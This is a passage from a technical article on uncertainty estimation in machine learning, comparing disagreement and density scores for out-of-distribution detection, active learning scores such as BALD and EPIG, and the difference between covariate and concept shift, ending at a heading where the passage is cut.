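The main experiment compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty. The regret task and OOD detection used the same trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the "near" OOD images came from CIFAR-100, and the "far" ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table shows four of the methods, with their rank among the fourteen:

| Method | What its score measures | Near OOD (AUROC) | Far OOD (AUROC) | Regret under log loss (0 is best) |
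|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement among five separately trained networks | 0.902 (1st) | 0.929 (2nd) | 0.478 (8th) |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | Density of an input's features in one network | 0.899 (2nd) | 0.935 (1st) | 0.438 (5th) |
| SWAG | Disagreement among networks sampled from around the end of training | 0.822 (11th) | 0.836 (12th) | 0.246 (2nd) |
| Evidential network | Spread of the Dirichlet distribution that one network outputs | 0.861 (5th) | 0.891 (6th) | 0.153 (1st) |

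The researchers measured how similar two rankings were with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The last column compares the regret rankings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Data | Regret and near OOD | Regret and far OOD | Regret, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
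| DCIC (median) | not tested | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians leave out three of the eight sets because their regret rankings changed too much from seed to seed. On CIFAR-10H the regret ranking was stable, so variation between seeds doesn't explain the low correlations. However, with only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 wouldn't be surprising even if the correlation across all such methods were 0.5.

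The higher values on APPA-REAL also need careful interpretation. The near OOD images there were drawings, dolls and animals whose faces had fooled a face detector. The methods detected these images with AUROCs of only 0.480 to 0.675, although a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and near OOD examples reached 0.98 using the same features. The correlation of 0.64 is therefore with a ranking of weak detectors.

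The result depends on the loss too. Measuring regret by error rate instead of log loss raised its correlation with near OOD detection on CIFAR-10H from 0.18 to 0.53. The two versions of regret had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other, so regret by error rate ranked the methods more like near OOD detection than like regret by log loss.

### What the rankings say about disagreement

These correlations are calculated across methods rather than across images, and the researchers used the same epistemic score from each method for both tasks. A correlation of 0.04 means that how well a method spots house numbers among pictures of animals and vehicles is almost unrelated to how well it finds its own errors. It doesn't mean that novelty and disagreement rank images differently.

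The closest comparison is between the first two rows of the table of methods, where one score measures disagreement and the other measures density. The two did about equally well on these images, scoring within 0.01 of each other on both OOD tests and differing by 0.04 on regret. However, they came from different networks, and similar averages can hide differences on individual images.

These experiments measure actual regret, which differs from disagreement because it includes mistakes that every hypothesis shares. The evidential network's score was the best at ranking images by regret, but the network's average regret across all cut-offs was the highest of the fourteen because its probabilities were so far off.

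Surprisingly, on CIFAR-10H the aleatoric estimate ranked images by log-loss regret better than the epistemic estimate did for thirteen of the fourteen methods, the exception being Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. This is possible because the networks' probabilities tended to be worst on images that people also labelled inconsistently. Across the test images, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, so a score that identified confusing images also ranked them well by regret.

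This overlap also explains why selective prediction and the regret task ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. The two tasks can conflict in principle. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one picture and the network predicts the same split. The expected loss is 1 bit, and none of it is regret. On a second picture, everyone says "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The expected loss is 0.86 bits, and all of it is regret. Selective prediction would decline the first picture before the second, and the regret task would do the opposite.

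Few of the data sets contain enough cases like this to matter. On one set of tree photographs, training networks on the full distribution of people's answers removed much of the regret, and the correlation between the two tasks fell to 0.25. The researchers conclude that the field needs more data with repeated labels on which total loss and regret differ.

### Which form of disagreement detects unfamiliar images

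Disagreement has several measures, and they don't respond to the same things. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three, each the expected regret under a different loss. Log loss gives mutual information. The Brier loss, a squared error on the probabilities, gives the average squared distance between each hypothesis and their mean. Error rate gives a measure that is zero whenever all the hypotheses pick the same label. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the values are:

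| Photograph | Probabilities of "cow" | Log loss (bits) | Brier loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Cow in thick fog | 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 |

Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information was the best of the three for OOD detection. This may be because, as with the foggy cow, an unfamiliar image can make some hypotheses less confident without changing their answers, and the error-rate measure can't detect that. But all three measure disagreement, so the result doesn't show that mutual information detects novelty better than a density score does.

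For selective prediction, the best measure was total uncertainty under the loss the task uses. The choice of loss matters once there are three or more labels. If a model gives "cow", "camel" and "horse" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one photograph, the chance of error is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another, the chance of error is only 0.4 but the entropy is 1.37 bits. A system that can decline only one photograph should decline the first if it is judged by error rate and the second if it is judged by log loss.

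Keeping several hypotheses also seems to help more with unfamiliar images than with ordinary mistakes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested many methods on ImageNet. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at far out-of-distribution detection. Evidential methods did poorly on both tasks, so the evidential network's first place on CIFAR-10H may not hold on other data or tasks.

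### Can one network give two separate signals?

Splitting a network's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is most useful if the two parts give different information. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions and found that the two parts mostly gave the same information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because confusing images are also rarer in the training data, but they put the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45.

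On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.88, but this is weaker evidence of failure than the ImageNet result. If the true quantities have a correlation of 0.87, as Paplhám and colleagues found for their networks, even perfect estimates would be highly correlated.

Paplhám and colleagues therefore tested the separation differently. They prove that if a system must limit both its total loss and its regret, the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A method with good estimates of both could then handle any such trade-off by changing the weights. In practice, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was typically only 3 to 9 percent closer to the optimum than its best single estimate. This excludes one DCIC set with unreliable rankings. The gains were just as small on the two sets where total loss and regret differed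 clearly.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggested taking the two signals from different methods instead. Mahalanobis distance was their best detector of images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. It was unrelated to how much people disagreed about an image's label, and its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. But they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. Also, the ordinary network's uncertainty is about the label in general, so it is high for a cow beside a camel as well as for a cow on sand.

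Inoshita and Ueno (2026) make the most direct attempt to act on two signals in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. They trained five networks on FERPlus, a set of face images, each labeled with an emotion by ten people. Their system rejects an image if the mutual information among the networks is high, reports that the expression is ambiguous if mutual information is low but average entropy is high, and otherwise gives an answer.

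As expected, average entropy tracked the annotators' disagreement slightly better than mutual information did, with rank correlations of 0.657 and 0.586. Mutual information was slightly better at telling corrupted faces from clean ones, with an average AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.587 for average entropy. Inoshita and Ueno also kept the networks' features fixed and varied only the final layer, but the resulting epistemic estimate didn't respond to corruption.

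Their headline result is that, with thresholds set to reject 70 percent of corrupted images, mutual information kept 1.8 times as many ambiguous clean faces as a single network's confidence did (18 percent versus 9.8 percent). Rejecting 70 percent of all images at random would have kept 30 percent of the ambiguous faces. Mutual information was thus usually higher on clean faces that people disagreed about than on corrupted images, the opposite of what the system needs.

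The signal also detected some kinds of novelty better than others. Its AUROC was 0.754 on images that weren't faces, but it did worse than a single network's confidence when a patch covered the middle of the face. On RAF-DB, another collection of faces, its AUROC was 0.538, close to chance. Inoshita and Ueno consider this reasonable because they see the change as harmless. But the ensemble's accuracy fell from about 86 percent on FERPlus to about 71 percent on RAF-DB, so its error rate about doubled even though the score barely separated the two datasets.

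### The comparison that is missing

None of these five studies tests concept ambiguity directly. Their unfamiliar images are either taken from other datasets or made by corrupting ordinary images, and their regret scores come from images much like the training data. No study leaves out of training a combination of features that would distinguish two rules that both fit every training label, so the experiments can compare novelty with label noise or network errors, but not with disagreement between rival concepts.

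The version of Waterbirds that Lee and colleagues used to test DivDis would be a good starting point, because the training set contains no picture whose bird and background conflict. A researcher could train networks on it and compute both a distance score and a disagreement score for four groups of new pictures:

1. Birds on their usual backgrounds.
2. Birds on the wrong background.
3. Birds on their usual backgrounds, with an irrelevant object such as a hot-air balloon added.
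4. Chest X-rays.

Comparing the second and third groups would be most informative, because both are new but only the second separates the bird rule from the background rule. Distance depends on the representation, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with several representations, including features from a network pretrained on other pictures. The X-rays would show whether disagreement misses inputs that every rule handles equally badly.

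This experiment wouldn't need fifty annotators per image, because whoever pastes a bird onto a background knows which bird it is. The researcher could therefore also measure each network's regret on the mismatched pictures. The choice of networks to compare would matter more. In Lee and colleagues' test, two networks that differed only in their random seed both ignored the bird, and such a pair might agree on every mismatched picture. This experiment should therefore include networks trained to differ, as in DivDis, alongside an ordinary ensemble.

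## Choosing examples to label: disputed inputs or representative ones

Most labels cost money or an expert's time, so a learner that can get only a few has to choose which inputs to have labelled. In pool-based active learning, the learner starts with some labelled inputs and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It gives each input in the pool an acquisition score, a person labels the inputs with the highest scores, and the learner retrains on the larger labelled set. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The standard baseline picks inputs at random.

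Most acquisition scores favour either inputs that the learner is unsure about or inputs that represent the rest of the pool.

### Labelling disputed inputs

Suppose a customer accepts every tile above some size, and the cut-off could be anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. Ten labels on randomly chosen tiles narrow the cut-off to a range of about 17 centimetres on average. If the learner instead always asks about the tile in the middle of the remaining range, half of the rules consistent with the labels so far accept it and half reject it. Each label then halves the range, and ten labels narrow it to about a millimetre.

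Entropy sampling picks the input whose average prediction has the highest entropy. This finds the middle tile because the customer's answers contain no noise. But it scores a cow on sand no higher than a picture of a cow beside a camel, even though the label of the second picture would not favour either rule.

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, uses several hypotheses that all fit the labels so far and requests labels for inputs on which they disagree. If V_c of the C committee members choose label c, one measure of disagreement is the vote entropy, −Σ (V_c/C)·log₂(V_c/C). The four rules split two against two on a cow on sand, which gives 1 bit, and agree on a cow on grass, which gives 0. Vote entropy does not account for confidence, so two members that give "cow" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing as much as two that give 0.99 and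 0.01.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), from Houlsby and colleagues in 2011, takes confidence into account:

BALD(x) = H(p̄(x)) − E_h[H(p_h(x))].

BALD scores each input by the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, which is 0.92 bits for the confident pair and 0.0003 bits for the hesitant one. For a Bayesian learner, it picks the single input whose label should give the most information about which hypothesis is true. If the learner requests many labels at once, the highest-scoring inputs may all give it the same information. For example, 500 photographs of cows on sand could fill the batch.

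### Labelling representative inputs

Settles and Craven proposed density weighting in 2008. It multiplies an uncertainty score U(x) by the input's average similarity to the N inputs in the pool:

U(x) · ( (1/N) Σ_j sim(x, x_j) )^β.

The exponent β controls how much similarity affects the score. An input that resembles nothing else in the pool gets a low score, however uncertain the learner is about it.

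Sener and Savarese's core-set method (2018) chooses inputs to label so that every input in the pool is close to a labelled one, without using uncertainty. A simple approximation is to repeatedly label the input farthest from its nearest labelled input. This selects the input with the highest nearest-neighbour novelty score, with the labelled inputs as the reference set. If the pool contained the chest X-ray, the core-set method would probably choose it first. A method designed to represent the pool can therefore favour its most unusual inputs, which density weighting avoids.

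TypiClust, from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, combines density with coverage:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool with a task that needs no labels, and use its features to measure distance.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled inputs after this round. If the round adds B labels, at least B clusters contain no labelled input yet.
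3. From each of the B largest of these clusters, label the most typical input. Typicality is 1 divided by the average distance to the 20 nearest neighbours.

The clusters matter because the most typical inputs tend to be near-copies of one another. On CIFAR-10, TypiClust did worse when Hacohen and colleagues removed the clustering, and also when they picked a random or an atypical input from each cluster.

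### How each approach wastes labels

The learner may already classify typical inputs correctly. If most of the pool shows cows on grass and camels on sand, TypiClust will mostly choose those images, and their labels will eliminate none of the four rules.

Coverage also ignores what the hypotheses predict. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, studied problems in which the same input can lead to several outcomes. One hypothesis might predict −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Both have the same mean and variance, so the variance between their average predictions is zero, but the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome is positive. On three benchmarks, an approximation to the mutual information matched or beat random choice, variance and core-set selection.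 Core-set selection was competitive only when the positions of the inputs already reflected the different outcomes.

Disagreement has the opposite weakness, because it can be highest on inputs that will never matter. In the earlier regression with a distance-based kernel, the variance was 1.00 at (10,10) and 0.96 at (1,−1), so BALD would select (10,10) for labeling first. Labeling it would leave the variance at (1,−1) unchanged, because the kernel treats points that far apart as unrelated.

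*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A similar model has to predict a function for inputs between 0 and 1, but the learner labels the inputs 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. With the paper's settings, each label provides half a bit of information about the function, or about 5 bits in total, but almost none of it is about the function between 0 and 1. With more labels, spaced farther apart, the total information grows without limit while the information about that range shrinks to zero.

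They also show the problem in a classification task with two features. The inputs come from a distribution with heavy tails, so a larger pool contains more extreme inputs. As the pool grew, the accuracy of a model trained on BALD's choices fell. With 100,000 inputs in the pool and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random choice. It failed because it doesn't take into account how often an input occurs. Distribution shift doesn't explain the failure, since the pool and the test inputs came from the same distribution.

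### A pool of four photographs

Suppose the cow and camel learner has narrowed its rules to two, and gives the animal rule a weight of 0.75 and the background rule 0.25. Its camera also occasionally returns a black frame. Each rule comes in two equally likely versions, one that calls black frames cows and one that calls them camels. Every version is certain of its answers. The table gives the share of each kind of photograph in deployment and the disagreement in bits of mutual information:

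| Photograph | Share | Disagreement | Share × disagreement | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 18% | 0.81 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Camel on grass | 1.9% | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.161 |
| Black frame | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The cow on grass comes first when ranking by share, but its label would teach the learner nothing. Ranking by disagreement puts the black frame first, and its label would help with one photograph in a thousand. Multiplying share by disagreement puts the cow on sand first, which is the right choice.

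But the product undervalues the camel on grass. It scores about a tenth as much as the cow on sand, even though labelling either photograph would show whether the animal rule or the background rule is right, and so settle how to classify both kinds. If the pool contained no cows on sand, a learner using the product might conclude that no photograph in the pool was worth labelling.

### Information about deployment

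The last column uses the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose. BALD measures how much the label y of a candidate x should reveal about the hypotheses. EPIG measures how much it should reveal about the label y* of another input x*, drawn at random from the inputs the system will have to handle:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*}[ I(y; y* | x, x*) ].

Labeling a camel on grass provides 0.81 bits about the label of any camel on grass or cow on sand. Together these make up 19.9 percent of deployment inputs, so the camel on grass has an EPIG of 0.199 × 0.81 = 0.161. The cow on sand has the same score.

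The result depends on the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the learner gave equal weight to all four rules in the earlier table, including the two that combine animal and ground. All four combinations of labels for a cow on sand and a camel on grass would then be equally likely, so knowing one label would give no information about the other. EPIG would equal the product for both photographs. The product is therefore a special case of EPIG that applies when labels are noise-free and give information only about photographs of the same kind.

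Bickford Smith and colleagues object to fixing BALD by removing unusual inputs from the pool beforehand, because a rare input can share features with common ones, as the camel on grass does, and its label is then informative about theirs. They add that when inputs have many dimensions, density is often an unreliable way to find the irrelevant ones.

In tests on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG matched or beat BALD with both random forests and neural networks. Its advantage was clearest in a task where the system only had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits equally often. Labellers marked the other eight digits "neither". EPIG kept its advantage even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, 80 percent of which was irrelevant to the task. A rough idea of the deployment distribution may therefore be enough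 for EPIG to beat a score that ignores that distribution.

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on EPIG, traces the score to MacKay's 1992 work. It also considers a variant that measures information about the model's parameters but discounts any that is irrelevant to a given set of test inputs. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts EPIG to estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people.

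EPIG is closely related to expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum introduced in 2001. In that method, the learner retrains once for each candidate input and possible label, with that example added, and estimates its error on the whole distribution. It then requests a label for the input expected to lower the error most. This is the best choice for a single label if the estimates are right, but with a pool of 50,000 inputs and ten classes it requires 500,000 retrained models for each query. In classification, the input with the highest EPIG is also the one expected to leave the lowest log loss after the update, according to the learner's current beliefs. EPIG avoids the retraining by using the joint predictions of hypotheses the learner already has.

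*When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to foundation models for tables, which receive the labelled rows as part of their input. Adding the candidate row with each possible label and rerunning the model shows what that label would change, without updating the weights. The EPIG score is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction on the target input.

### Small budgets and large ones

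Hacohen and colleagues argue that the better strategy depends on the budget, which is the total number of labels the learner has, including those from earlier rounds. In their simplest model, 80 percent of inputs belong to an easy region, where the error is e^(−n) after n labels in that region. The other 20 percent belong to a hard region, where learning is ten times slower and the error is e^(−0.1n). After m labels sampled at random from both regions, one more label in the easy region lowers the total error by about 0.8·e^(−0.8m), and one in the hard region by about 0.02·e^(−0.02m). The easy region gives the larger reduction until m reaches about 4.7, after which extra labels should go to the hard region. The units are arbitrary, but a similar switch occurs in many models where error falls quickly with more labels.

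Experiments showed the same pattern. With an average of one to ten new labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat every other strategy on several image collections. Entropy, margin (the gap between the two most probable classes), BALD and core-set selection did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. A method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2 percent accuracy with ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4 percent improvement over random choice. With large labelling budgets, TypiClust did worse than the uncertainty scores.

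*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) tested a reversed version of TypiClust that labels the least typical input in each cluster. With a large labeling budget, this beat random selection but was not competitive with the best strategies. The paper also describes SelectAL, a procedure for choosing the kind of strategy that suits the current budget.

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores fail at small budgets only because a network trained on a few pictures estimates its uncertainty badly. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margin to choose pictures for a new learner. Choosing the most uncertain pictures did even worse than the ordinary uncertainty scores. But this doesn't show that labelling disputed inputs would fail if the learner could identify them. A network trained on the whole dataset is uncertain mainly about pictures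 that are confusing in themselves, while the rules that fit ten labels may disagree about quite different pictures, including easy ones.

A learner that requests few new labels may already have many. In Lee and colleagues' test of DivDis on Waterbirds, the learner requested only 16 labels, but it already had a full labelled training set. The only open question was whether to classify by bird or by background, so it made sense to label disputed pictures. A learner that starts with ten labels also has to find out what typical birds look like.

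### Labelling where the model is most wrong

So far, we have assumed that the learner must estimate its own uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues tested a learner that knows its true regret on every picture in the pool. They used seven of the eight real DCIC image sets because the eighth was too small. On most sets, the learner began with 500 labelled images and added the 500 with the highest regret in each of eight rounds.

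When networks trained on the full distribution of people's answers, average accuracy over the rounds stayed within 3 percent of random choice on every set. When each image had a single label, choosing by regret did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven sets. Standard scores, such as entropy or mutual information computed from the same network, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. The table shows accuracy for the four single-label sets on which they tested nine standard scores:

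| Image set | Random, average | True regret, average | Best standard score, average | Random, final | True regret, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |

Regret was a poor guide early on but not at the end, as the final columns show. After the last round, it beat random choice on all four sets, and on five of the seven overall, although its lead on Pig is too small to mean much with three runs. This fits the finding that difficult examples become useful as the budget grows.

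Paplhám and colleagues say the result was poor because regret concerns the current model on a single input, while expected error reduction concerns the retrained model on all inputs. An unusual photograph can have high regret even if labelling it would barely improve the model's predictions on other photographs. Labelling 500 images at a time may make this worse, because the learner can choose many images that provide the same information.

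This result doesn't always hold. When networks trained on the full distribution of people's age guesses in APPA-REAL, choosing faces by true regret gave a lower error than random choice for all fourteen methods, and ten did even better with one of their own uncertainty estimates. With a single label per face, true regret beat the method's own epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen. But one method, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of the last layer, had an average error of 26.9 years when choosing by true regret and 7.3 years when choosing at random.

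Paplhám and colleagues also ran active learning on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Random choice gave an average accuracy of 77.6 percent. On the same type of network, two approximations to mutual information gave 78.6 and 77.5 percent, so neither improved much on random choice. A deep ensemble of five networks reached 83.1 percent when it chose by mutual information, but an ensemble usually predicts better than a single network, whichever images it trains on, so the selection method may explain only part of the gain.

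Deep Deterministic Uncertainty gives the most direct evidence about novelty. This density score was one of the two best methods on both OOD tests but ranked thirteenth of fourteen at active learning. Its average accuracy was 67.3 percent when it chose the lowest-density images and 73.3 percent when it chose by its aleatoric estimate. The pool contained only ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the low-density ones were unusual examples of the ten classes rather than images from outside the dataset.

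## Covariate shift and concept shift

The inputs a learner meets in use seldom occur in the same proportions as its training inputs. To describe such a change, researchers split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is the probability of each label for that input. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same photograph can get a different label. The joint distribution also factors as p(y) · p(x | y). In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. During a flu outbreak, more patients have flu, but flu still causes the same symptoms.

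The term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Others soon used it differently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found one paper that defines covariate shift as a change in p(y | x), though the term usually means that p(y | x) stays fixed, and another that gives two definitions that aren't equivalent. They also contradict themselves about label shift, which they call prior probability shift, writing in the body of the paper that p(x | y) stays fixed but in the conclusion that p(y | x) does.

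In the vocabulary of OOD detection, as Li and colleagues describe it, covariate shift is a change that preserves the label, such as added noise or a cartoon version of a photograph, and semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training. The chest X-ray is a semantic shift for the cow and camel classifier.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes in *Environment and Distribution Shift* that covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the label. If the mix of photographs changes to 90 percent camels on sand and 10 percent cows on grass, p(x) and p(y) both change, but p(y | x) and p(x | y) do not.

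### One change, two descriptions

Suppose instead that the training photographs are half cows on grass and half camels on sand, as before, and that all four combinations are equally common in deployment. If the supervisor uses "cow" for the animal, the four rules that fit the training data perform as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the animal | 100% | 100% |
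| Reads the background | 100% | 50% |
| "Cow" if the animal is a cow or the ground is grass | 100% | 75% |
| "Cow" only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass | 100% | 75% |

If we describe the inputs by animal and background, this is covariate shift. The frequencies of the combinations have changed, but each combination would get the same label as before.

If the photographs are described by background alone, the shift is concept shift. Grass and sand each still make up half of them, so p(x) is unchanged, but p(camel | sand) has fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though "camel" means the same thing. The type of shift therefore depends on the representation, as density does. This matters in practice because a learner given only the background can't exceed 50 percent accuracy in deployment, however many new labels it gets, while one given both features needs only two new labels.

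The classification can also depend on the direction of cause. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether there has been fraud. When the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, they define concept shift as a change in p(x | y) with p(y) fixed. An animal's species arguably causes its appearance in a photograph. Cows are still half of the animals, but the share of cows photographed on sand has risen from 0 to 50 percent, so the example is concept shift by this definition, even when described by both features. Defining both shifts by p(y | x), regardless of causal direction, avoids this result.

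### Ambiguity is not concept shift

The claim that p(y | x) stayed the same is problematic for a cow on sand, because the training distribution contains no such photograph and so does not define p(y | x) there. The value comes from the supervisor. The supervisor's rule has not changed, since they would have called the animal a cow all along.

Concept shift makes some of the old labels wrong. For example, a photograph correctly labelled "cow" last year would now be labelled "camel". Every old label is still right under concept ambiguity, so the learner can keep all 1,000 photographs and needs only a few more.

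Ambiguity does explain why some covariate shifts do harm. The argument behind the 2ε bound, which limits how often accurate rules can disagree in training, also sets a minimum error in deployment. If q is the deployment distribution, then

err_q(f) + err_q(g) ≥ q(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

The animal and background rules disagree on half of the new photographs, so at least one of them must be wrong on at least a quarter, whatever the supervisor meant by "cow". By contrast, all four rules would still make no errors if the mix shifted to 90 percent camels on sand, or if every picture contained a hot-air balloon, even though the balloon would make every picture novel.

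A covariate shift can also increase error without ambiguity. Suppose every well-fitting rule mislabels 30 percent of night photographs and nothing else. If night photographs go from 5 to 85 percent of the inputs, the error rises from 1.5 to 25.5 percent, even if the rules all agree on every label.

### Reweighting the training data

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. It counts each training example in proportion to how much more common that input is in deployment:

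E_deployment[loss] = E_training[ w(x) · loss ], with w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x).

Suppose the 1,000 training photographs include 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, and the four kinds are equally common in deployment. Each cow on sand or camel on grass gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5, and each of the other photographs gets 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. The background rule mislabels 10 percent of the training photographs, but its weighted error is 100 × 5/1,000, or 50 percent, the same as its error in deployment.

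If there were only one photograph of each mismatched kind, each of the two photographs would have a weight of 250. The background rule's weighted error would still be 50 percent, but the estimate would depend on two labels. If someone had mislabelled the cow on sand as a camel, the animal rule and the background rule would both have a weighted error of 25 percent.

The method fails completely when the training set has no mismatched photographs. The two kinds it does contain each get a weight of 0.5, and all four rules have a weighted error of zero. The identity holds only if every input that occurs in deployment can also occur in training. We can tell from the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1, that half of the deployment inputs lie outside the training data, but we can't tell what their labels are.

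Shimodaira's main result is that, given enough data, the density ratio is the best weight when no rule in the hypothesis class matches the truth, and equal weights are best when one does. A class without the true rule has to make errors somewhere, and density-ratio weights move them to inputs that are rare in deployment. If the class contains the true rule, no adjustment is needed because covariate shift doesn't change the right answer for any input, and unequal weights make the estimate noisier. For moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

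Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a case from lending. A lender learns whether applicants default only if it approves them, but it keeps everyone's application forms. It can therefore estimate the chance of approval for each kind of applicant and weight the approved ones by the inverse. If it approves 20 percent of some group, each approved member counts five times. If it automatically rejects everyone below a certain income, their chance of approval is zero and the weight is undefined. Rules that fit the approved applicants well may then give those below the cutoff very different chances of default. Methods for such cases rely on assumptions, such as a linear model with Gaussian noise.

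### Training a rival to disagree

If disagreement among well-fitting rules makes a covariate shift dangerous, one can look for that disagreement in a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test of this kind, which they call the Detectron:

1. Take the deployed classifier and train a rival of the same type to reproduce the training labels but contradict the classifier on the new batch. Give the disagreements so little weight that all of them together count for less than one more correct training label.
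2. Remove the inputs on which the rival disagreed, and train another rival on the rest, up to five in all. The score is the share of the batch that any rival contradicted.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times on fresh batches from the training distribution. Raise an alarm if the new batch scores higher than 95 percent of these.

If the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the ground can both fit every training label. In a batch of 20 new photographs, 10 of which show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the two classifiers would disagree on those 10. If all 20 showed cows on grass or camels on sand, another classifier that fits the training labels could disagree with the animal classifier only by treating particular photographs as exceptions.

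Large networks can learn such exceptions, which is the grue problem again. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained rival models for too long, the models disagreed on all inputs, even ordinary ones, and the test became useless. The researchers therefore stop training early, which in effect restricts the hypothesis class.

They tested the method on three shifts that were known to reduce accuracy: a new set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart disease records from different health systems. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each test detected at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs:

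| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.66 |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 0.23 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.32 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy of the average prediction | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |

The distance score did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs look much like the old ones. Networks that differed only in their random seed almost never revealed the change of hospital, but networks trained to disagree nearly always did. The heart disease column is less informative because the Detectron used decision trees there, while the other two tests used neural networks.

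All three shifts in the table were harmful, so the table doesn't show how often the test raises an alarm over a harmless one. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) points out that a rival may exist even when the deployed classifier is still right. In the cows and camels example, a classifier that uses the animal makes no mistakes in deployment, but a rival that uses the ground contradicts it on half of the photographs. If the supervisor had meant the ground, the same classifier would be wrong on half of them, even though the training set and photographs would be unchanged. No test without labels can distinguish the two situations, so the Detectron finds shifts that could be harmful, whether or not they are.

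### Later versions of the test

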